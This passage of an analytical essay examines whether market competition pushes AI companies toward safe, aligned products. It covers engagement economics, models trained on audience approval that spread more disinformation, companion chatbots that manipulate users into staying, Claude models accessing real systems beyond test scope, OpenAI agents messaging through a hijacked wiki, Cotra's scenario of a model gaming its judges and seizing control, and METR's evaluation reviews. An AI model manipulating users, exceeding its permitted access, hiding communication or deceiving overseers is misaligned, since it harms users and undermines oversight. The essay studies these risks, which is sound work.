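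1/(1 − c) + m/(1 − m)

items, and its net benefit to the person is

(v − W)/(1 − c) − mW/(1 − m).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit the person wanted, and the second covers the overrun. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app. The results below use v = 3, W = 1 and c = 0.8.

| Moreishness (m) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
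| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

If a company gradually raised its product's moreishness, people would stay longer and longer, then suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the version that keeps people longest gives them a net benefit of zero.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If better content raised c from 0.8 to 0.9 and left moreishness at zero, people would view 10 items instead of 5, and their benefit would double to 20. Raising moreishness to 5/6 instead would also lengthen visits to 10 items, but their benefit would fall to 5. The company can't distinguish these cases by visit length alone. An AI model might lengthen conversations by giving better answers or by ending each one with an intriguing offer, and a company that measured only time would count both as improvements. A subscription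 company that treats time as a sign of satisfaction can make the same mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues don't include rival companies, but the market argument could still hold under their assumptions. They assume that a person's reflective side chooses which app to open, so a rival offering a benefit of 10 should win people away from an app offering 1. This depends on people predicting their own behavior accurately and not also choosing apps on impulse.

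### Products people wish did not exist

Someone with perfect self-control may still keep using a product they dislike if being the only person without it would be worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), with more than 1,000 US college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which would normally suggest that both apps are valuable to their users.

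The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the student's own. This time, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for the deactivation. On average, students would pay $24 for it on TikTok and $6 on Instagram.

The TikTok figures imply that the average student is $24 worse off than if nobody had the app, but would be $79 worse off as the only one to quit. Staying therefore makes sense even for people who wish the app would disappear. Students most often told Bursztyn and colleagues that they stayed for fear of missing out. The same method gave a clearly positive value for map apps, so the negative results weren't just a product of the method or of a general dislike of technology.

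Only 57% of students who started the TikTok survey and 46% who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have liked the apps less than other students. Still, the result is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument that billions of people would not adopt an agent that works against them, because people can adopt a product because everyone else has. An AI agent that manages someone's bills creates little pressure of this kind, but students whose classmates all write with AI may feel they would fall behind if they stopped.

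### Training models to win an audience

Companies can also train AI directly on what attracts customers, voters or readers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what else this training changes. The title alludes to an essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, served as the audience by playing 20 people with different personalities. Each simulated person read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages.

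The models were trained in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to them. Text feedback also teaches it to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' messages for false or harmful content, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy.

In the table below, a win rate is the percentage of contests a model won against its untrained version. The other rows give the percentage of messages with each problem. "RFT" is rejection fine-tuning and "TFB" is text feedback.

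| | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| **Elections:** win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
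| **Social media:** win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Nearly every problem became more common, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article gave the toll as at least 78. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which almost tripled, adding about 31,000 false posts in every million.

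But dishonesty did not always increase with success. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, while Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but hardly sold any better. The paper's abstract makes the link look more consistent than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3%, the larger gain of the two, increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

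A simulated audience lets researchers run thousands of contests cheaply and change only the training. The results are good evidence that rewarding approval can make a model less truthful when the audience doesn't check its claims. In one case, El and Zou also compared the simulation with real people, who preferred the pitches from Llama trained with text feedback in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The simulated audience preferred them in 55.9%.

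But the simulated buyers never received the watch case. A real customer who expected silicone and got hard plastic could return it and leave a bad review, which is how reputation is supposed to work. The people in the human test also judged only the pitches, and El and Zou didn't repeat that test for votes or social media posts. The experiment can't show how much deception would persist in a real market. It probably applies more to elections and news than to watch cases, because voters and readers are less likely to find out that a message was false.

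### Companions that delay goodbye

The clearest evidence that AI products hold on to people comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it chatted briefly, said goodbye and recorded the reply.

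The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, the companion said it would suffer without the user, hinted at a secret or acted as though the user needed its permission to leave. Such replies followed 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. None followed farewells on Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation and, unlike the others, sold no premium extras at the time.

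Advertising alone doesn't explain these differences. PolyBuzz and Talkie showed ads, but so did Chai, which had the lowest manipulation rate of the five apps that sold extras. Replika had no ads, and its rate was more than twice Chai's. Revenue from subscriptions and extras also depends on keeping users, and six apps are too few to separate the effects.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it said there was one more thing it wanted to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. All five tactics tested kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did.

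Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to send more messages after every tactic, but enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, people repeated that they wanted to leave. These extra minutes closely resemble the overrun in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

In a final experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more likely to say they would quit the app or criticize it to others. This supports the market argument, but needy or coercive language increased these reactions most, while the tactic that kept people longest appealed to their curiosity. A company that learned from customers' reactions might drop the needy replies and keep the ones that provoke curiosity, much as training on approval can remove gushing flattery and leave the milder kind. De Freitas and colleagues also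 note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run. A bad reputation therefore costs these companies less future profit.

Companion apps are also finding ways to charge for conversation itself. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described limits on how much they could talk. If people can pay to lift such a limit, a subscription company profits directly when they find a conversation hard to end.

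### Advertising reaches chatbots

General-purpose chatbots now have advertising too. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, announced tests of ads on the free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month plan. More expensive plans would have no ads. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and not optimize for time spent.

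OpenAI appears to have designed ChatGPT to keep ads separate from answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system selects ads and another writes replies. This protects the couple from an answer that favors an advertiser, but OpenAI still has an incentive to keep them talking, because longer conversations leave room for more ads. They depend on the promise about time to protect them from that, and they can't check for themselves whether it is kept. Former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig has warned in *The New York Times* about the strong commercial incentives, as the trade publication Communicate reports in an article on whether OpenAI's principles will last.

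In January, OpenAI said that ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was accepting some health and finance advertisers and had revised its rules four times since March. This doesn't necessarily break the original promise, which concerned where ads appear, not who can buy them.

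Advertising is still a small business for OpenAI relative to its audience. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at $1 billion a year in August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar per user per year, while a Go subscriber pays $96. For now, OpenAI gains far more from persuading a free user to subscribe than from keeping that user talking. That could change if advertising grows. Stan discusses whether it could bring in $100 billion a year by 2030, which would be about $83 for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in October.

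Free users can turn ads off if they accept a lower daily limit, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. They can also switch to Claude, which Anthropic promised in February to keep free of ads. Respondents to Zou's survey were averse to sponsored answers, which suggests that Anthropic's promise has commercial value.

### The social media cases

Social media companies have depended on advertising for much longer, and in 2026 several US courts examined how this dependence affected their products. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young user's addiction and awarded $6 million in damages (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The jury concluded that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). Both companies have appealed.

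A New Mexico jury found in March that Meta had committed thousands of violations, which carried a penalty of $375 million. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that the judge ordered another $567 million in August to address harm to young people. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, and imposed restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta disputes the verdict.

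Shortly before releasing Muse, Meta settled with most other states, ending a trial in Oakland, California, in its second week. The states had sought about $200 billion and will receive $17 billion, according to Education Week's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026), or up to $18 billion, according to ABC News. Meta also agreed to block notifications during the school day and set daily time limits, according to Arundel's *3 things districts need to know* (2026).

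The settlement ended the trial before a verdict, and the appeals could overturn the Los Angeles decision. These cases also concern children, who may have less self-control than the adults who buy AI subscriptions. But they are still a problem for the market argument, because Meta had plenty of competitors. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube face similar claims, and several attorneys general called the harm an "industrywide problem". When every company earns more from longer use, competition doesn't remove their shared incentive to prolong it. In this case, it took lawsuits to get limits on teenagers' time.

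### Customers who pay to finish sooner

The best reply is that AI companies have many paying customers, including large businesses, a source of income that social media companies mostly lacked. A law firm that wants its contracts reviewed in two minutes would complain about an agent that kept its lawyers chatting for an hour. OpenAI says its long-term focus is still on products that people and businesses value enough to pay for.

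Advertising also pays for free access, and many of ChatGPT's billion users could not or would not pay $8 a month. A ban on ads might leave them with a worse model or none, and it wouldn't stop a subscription company from making its product habit-forming.

Companies can also compete by taking up less of people's time. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave, and Anthropic has already used its lack of ads to attract customers. This strategy is more likely to work than competing on unbiased mortgage advice, because people can check on their phones how long they spend in an app. If the couple find that paying the bills takes five minutes with one agent and an hour with another, they can decide which to cancel without an expert's help.

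That works well for chores, which people want to finish. It works less well for companionship and entertainment, where a long visit may be what someone wanted, and where the user may not know until later whether it was. Many people choose free products for these uses, so the customers with the strongest reason to demand an AI that lets them go are often the ones who bring in money by staying.

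## Faults that customers cannot detect

Much of what worries AI safety researchers is a credence quality, which buyers cannot judge even after years of use. People can check on their phones how long they spend with an AI agent, but they have no similar way to check how it would behave with far more power than they have given it, or whether its maker would catch it misbehaving.

Some faults appear only in situations that few customers encounter. Others occur on the company's own computers, where customers can't look. Sometimes the company doesn't know about them either. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Someone who used Claude for recipes and spreadsheets during those months would have had no reason to complain.

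### How good products disappear

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed what this kind of ignorance can do to a market. His example was used cars, whose owners know much more about them than buyers do. Suppose equal numbers of good, fair and bad cars are for sale, with these invented values.

| Car | Lowest price the owner accepts | Value to a buyer who knows the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $10,000 | $12,000 |
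| Fair | $6,000 | $7,200 |
| Bad | $2,000 | $2,400 |

Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should be sold. But a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $7,200, and at that price the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers realize this and lower their offers to $4,800, the average for fair and bad cars. The owners of fair cars then keep theirs too. Only bad cars sell, for $2,400 at most, although many buyers would have paid $12,000 for a good one.

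The same thing could happen to AI agents. Suppose half of the companies are careful, which costs them $20 a month per customer, and half are careless, which costs them $10. Customers would pay $25 for an agent they knew was made carefully and $12 for one they knew was not. If they can't tell the difference, they will pay $18.50, the average of the two, and the careful companies will lose money on every customer. If at least 62% of companies were careful, customers would pay enough to keep the careful ones in business, but each of those companies could then save $10 per customer by quietly becoming careless.

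In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, sellers can't change the quality of their cars, whereas an AI company decides how good its product is. A careful company that can't charge for its care can stay in the market by keeping the features customers notice and spending less on the rest. How much safety it would drop depends on how far safety overlaps with those features, since some of the work that makes a model safer also makes it follow instructions better, which customers notice. Managers may also pay for safety because they care about it, a motive that Akerlof's model leaves out.

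Reputation is a common remedy for Akerlof's problem, but it works only if customers eventually discover the faults. The company in the earlier example could save $20 million by skimping on testing, and its future profits were worth $90 million. If q, the chance that customers notice and leave, is 0.01, skimping puts only 0.01 × 90 = $0.9 million at risk. The company's future profits would have to be worth more than $2 billion for the expected loss to outweigh the saving. A leading AI company may have that much to lose, but a bigger company can usually also save more by skimping.

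### What a million good conversations prove

Zuckerberg infers that companies must have solved alignment if billions of people come to use their agents. He is treating mass adoption as a very large test of alignment.

Suppose a model gets through a million conversations without a failure. If it fails with probability p each time, and the conversations are independent, the chance of a perfect record is

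(1 − p)^1,000,000.

This chance drops to 5% when p is about three in a million, so the record shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. A rate that low is excellent for an agent that pays bills, but across a billion conversations a day it would still allow about 3,000 failures.

The calculation assumes that users notice every failure. If they notice only one in 100, a million conversations without a complaint are compatible with a failure rate of three in 10,000.

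The result also applies only to conversations of the same kind. Suppose one conversation in ten million gives the agent an opportunity to do something disastrous, and the agent always takes it. There is a 90% chance that the million conversations include no such opportunity, which would leave the agent with a perfect record. A billion conversations would include about 100. Mass adoption therefore provides evidence about rare situations, including some that no researcher would think to test, if people recognize the failures.

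But it provides little evidence about new situations, such as one in which a more capable successor to the couple's agent runs a bank. The conversations also aren't really independent, because millions of people use copies of the same model. If a change in the world triggers a fault, many copies could fail on the same day.

Incidents involving Anthropic's models show how much a model's behavior depends on its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment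 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations.

| Records examined | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| About 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
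| 43 AISI test runs of Mythos 5 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The rows involve different models and incidents of different severity, and all the tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers' versions have, so the rows don't measure the risk to an ordinary customer. Still, serious misbehavior can seem extremely rare or alarmingly common depending on which records one counts, and ordinary customers mostly see situations where it is rare.

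### Good behavior where people are looking

Companies also train models to behave well in the situations that customers and testers see. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) argues that this could make a model commercially successful without making it safe.

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research, rewarding it when people or automatic measures judge its work good. The argument assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can without pausing, that this kind of training is enough to make Alex extremely capable, and that Magma takes only basic precautions against an AI takeover. Cotra adopts the first and third assumptions to find out what would happen without special effort, and doesn't claim they are true.

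Magma works hard on everyday safety. When its staff find that Alex deceives people in some situation, they create similar opportunities for deception in training, penalize Alex for taking them, and test it on new examples. Cotra expects this to remove any bad behavior that people can recognize and test for, including faults that would stop Magma from selling Alex, such as making prejudiced remarks, encouraging self-harm or deleting a customer's entire codebase. Eventually Alex passes every safety test Magma can devise.

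A model could achieve this by being honest in general, or by doing whatever its judges reward, which means being honest whenever they would catch a lie. Cotra argues that training favors the second kind of model, because human judges make systematic mistakes and a model that understands those mistakes can score higher by exploiting them.

The difference becomes dangerous once people lose track of what the model is doing. As Magma puts many copies of Alex to work, research speeds up and the staff understand less and less of it. Alex might then get more reward by taking control of the reward process than by pleasing people. If Magma caught and penalized a failed attempt, Alex might only learn to wait for a better opportunity. Cotra concludes that if all three assumptions hold, an AI takeover is more likely than not.

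The period before anything goes wrong in Cotra's scenario matters most for the market argument, because customers would be delighted with Alex, and Magma would have fixed every fault that cost it sales. The weakest step in Cotra's argument is the inference from what would earn the most reward to what training actually produces. Training might instead teach a model habits of honesty that persist when nobody is checking, in which case the same commercial pressure would have produced real safety.

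Later evidence supports some of the premises. Research on sycophancy has shown that training on people's approval rewards their mistakes. It is also now hard to know why a model passes a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI, a government institute, disagree about why. The models could have been trained better, or they could have recognized that they were being tested. Customers can hardly be expected to determine which explanation is right.

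Other evidence is more reassuring. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considered most current models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. The incidents of 2026 don't closely fit Cotra's story either. Alex would have passed those tests and waited, whereas Mythos 5 misbehaved in a test that recorded everything it did. It seems to have pursued an assigned task much too far, which is dangerous but easier to discover than deception by a model that waits. This is limited comfort, since a successful deception would not appear in any list of incidents.

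### METR's review of Anthropic

Experts with inside information can judge more than customers can, but not everything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued at length that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It gave several reasons, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other faults. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, and listed ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

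METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, published its review of this argument on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had probably been low as of July, which they described as their best guess. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

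Wide adoption is poor evidence that a model is aligned. Enormous numbers of customers were using the models METR reviewed, but the reviewers thought the world was safe from those models mainly because of what they couldn't do, and companies compete to remove those limits.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who had read all 186 published pages would therefore have come away with too favorable a view. The reviewers' own view was also partial, because they worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

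METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. If so, there may be a good safety reason for the secrecy as well as the ordinary commercial one. Either way, competition gives a company a reason to hide some of the evidence customers would need to judge it.

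The public and private versions can differ subtly. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

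### Tests and certificates

Used-car markets have partly solved Akerlof's problem. Manufacturers inspect, repair and certify used cars and sell them with an extended warranty, and buyers pay extra for the assurance. A buyer doesn't have to understand engines, because the manufacturer has checked the car and will pay for repairs if it missed a fault.

A safety certificate could help AI customers in the same way, but only if careless companies have trouble getting one. In the earlier example where half of the companies are careful, if 95% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones would pass a test, a company that passes is careful with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. Customers would pay up to $21.88 for its agent, which covers the $20 cost of being careful. If careless companies learn to train for the test and 90% of them pass, the probability falls to 51%, customers will pay only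 $18.68, and the careful companies lose money again.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that leading labs regularly publish capability scores but leave most safety benchmarks blank.

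Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on auditing companies' claims, most of which are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks evaluators should instead investigate open questions as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists with no financial stake in speed could help write standards, and readers could tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra concedes that staff time and trade secrets limit how much evaluators can publish, and that METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in left out its prompts and code.

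### Who checks the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on the company it evaluates may hesitate to criticize it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts this concern in principle, stating that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* that the team has six people and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. The lack of a veto improves on the terms of the October 20 review, but Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. METR may disclose when redactions affected its findings.

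In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research center that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside, and that METR has too few people for the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. Mills adds that evaluators and AI companies share some of the same funders.

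METR's record partly answers these doubts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered some of the company's conclusions about model behavior and monitoring overconfident. In May 2026, METR found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026). An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written either review. A company's power to end an evaluator's access is still a problem, because it matters most when the evaluator has found something that could seriously damage the company.

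Comparisons between companies would help customers more than a report on one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot project that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally, and customers have almost no other way to learn about those risks. Each company had to approve the release of its own confidential information.

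Even an excellent evaluator can't discipline a company if customers ignore the findings. In the earlier example, if an evaluator were certain to discover skimping, the company would keep quality up only if customers providing more than about 22% of its profit would then leave for good. There is little evidence yet on whether customers would leave. Ramp's spending figures for October can't settle the question, because METR published its review only on the 20th and agreed that the risk was low.

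### Reporting one's own incidents

Companies can also publish their own failures. Last Week in AI (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents in September. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the events in Anthropic's August report, a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Customers would probably never have discovered these failures themselves.

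Companies' voluntary reports of faults can come late. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did.

Reports can also be incomplete even when a company is trying to be open. In July, Anthropic disclosed three of its four unauthorized break-ins after a search that had missed some relevant transcripts. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic evidently searched more thoroughly because it expected an outside reader. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

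A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will seem to have more than a rival that doesn't look, so customers who see only the published reports may wrongly conclude that the rival's product is safer. If they switch, the first company loses business for disclosing its incidents, and the next company to find one has a reason to keep quiet. Common rules on what companies must search for and report would make the numbers comparable.

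## The race to be first and the time left for safety

A company that wants to be first may feel it has no time for a thorough search for incidents. AI companies compete for customers, who pay every month and can leave if the product disappoints them, so this competition can reward care. They also compete to reach research milestones, such as an AI that can do most of the work of building its successor, because whoever gets there early may gain a lasting advantage. In that race, every month spent on care gives rivals time to get ahead, and customers may have no say in who wins.

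### When next year counts for less

The reputation condition shows how a race can cancel the pressure from customers. The company in the earlier example earned $10 million a year and could save $20 million by skimping on testing, but it put future profits worth $90 million at risk. If it counts next year's profit at only half of this year's (δ = 0.5) instead of 90%, its future profits are worth

0.5 × 10/(1 − 0.5) = $10 million.

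Skimping now saves the company $20 million and costs it at most $10 million, so it will skimp even if every customer notices and leaves for good. With these figures, vigilant customers make no difference once δ falls below two thirds.

This can happen even if managers aren't unusually impatient. Suppose they would normally value next year's profit at 90% of this year's, but see a 44% chance that a rival's breakthrough will make their product worthless within the year. Then δ is 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5. A race can also increase the gain from skimping on safety. If the time saved raised the company's chance of winning a $1 billion prize by ten percentage points, that time would be worth $100 million on average, which is more than even the patient company stood to lose.

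Zuckerberg expects people to choose agents based on trust. If he is right, the careful company may also win, but a lab doesn't need anyone's trust to reach a research milestone.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The experts rated competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if organizations and governments carried on as usual. In their judgment, practical countermeasures would lower that chance to below 10%.

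### An early model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave an early mathematical model of such a race. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster.

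A team that cuts precautions is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The balance depends on the number of teams, n, and on their enmity, e, which runs from 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning to 1 if that would be as bad as a disaster. It also depends on μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When no team knows how skilled anyone is, each chooses a safety level of

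μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams face an 80% chance. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 0% and 60%.

Disaster is more likely when the teams know how skilled they are. With two teams and full enmity, the chance rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own skill, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. If the teams also know each other's skill, the leader cuts precautions whenever its rival is close behind.

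This model has no customers, so the teams cannot lose business. It also assumes that teams choose their precautions only once, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and change course.

### Three labs and a shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster labs would go when competing than under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

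Gan's example has three labs. At full speed, each puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The period then lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the number of labs, the duration and the risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the split of computing power. All the inputs are illustrative, not estimates of what real labs are doing.

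Going slower gives safety research longer to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it also means the labs spend more months running models that are already dangerous. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Gan combines the two effects into the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. Hazard adds up over time, and a total of 0.12 means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. At full speed, one more month of delay reduces the total hazard by 0.083.

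If one rule bound all three labs, they would lose little by waiting. Each lab's chance of beating the others would stay the same, and its future profits would be worth 0.25% less for each month of delay. The labs would therefore benefit from continuing to slow down until another month reduced the hazard by less than 0.25%.

A lab that chooses its own speed demands a much larger reduction. Speeding up adds to a danger that threatens all three labs' future profits, but the lab counts only the threat to its own, which triples the required reduction to 0.75%. Speed also helps it beat the other two to a commercial prize. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Because one lab's gain in this race is another's loss, the industry as a whole gains nothing from hurrying.

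In symbols, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)w.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ measures how much a head start helps, and w is the prize's share of the labs' combined future value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and w = 0.5, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times what the labs would require under a common rule.

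| | Required value of a month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, a research share of 0.06% would therefore be more computing power than a lab's entire supply at the start, even though such a share looks like a complete halt.

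Requiring every lab to put 25% of its computing power into safety would also lower the chance of catastrophe, to 53.6% with racing and 4.1% under a common rule. Racing labs would cancel part of the benefit by going faster.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan assumes, rather than predicts, that labs will race this fast, putting half of their computing power into research, and then works out how much a head start must matter to make that worthwhile. No value would fit this assumption if the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months or if the risk at full speed were below about 12%. If labs do move that fast despite a danger that large, impatience and neglect of the shared danger can't fully explain it, and the prize for being first must account for the rest.

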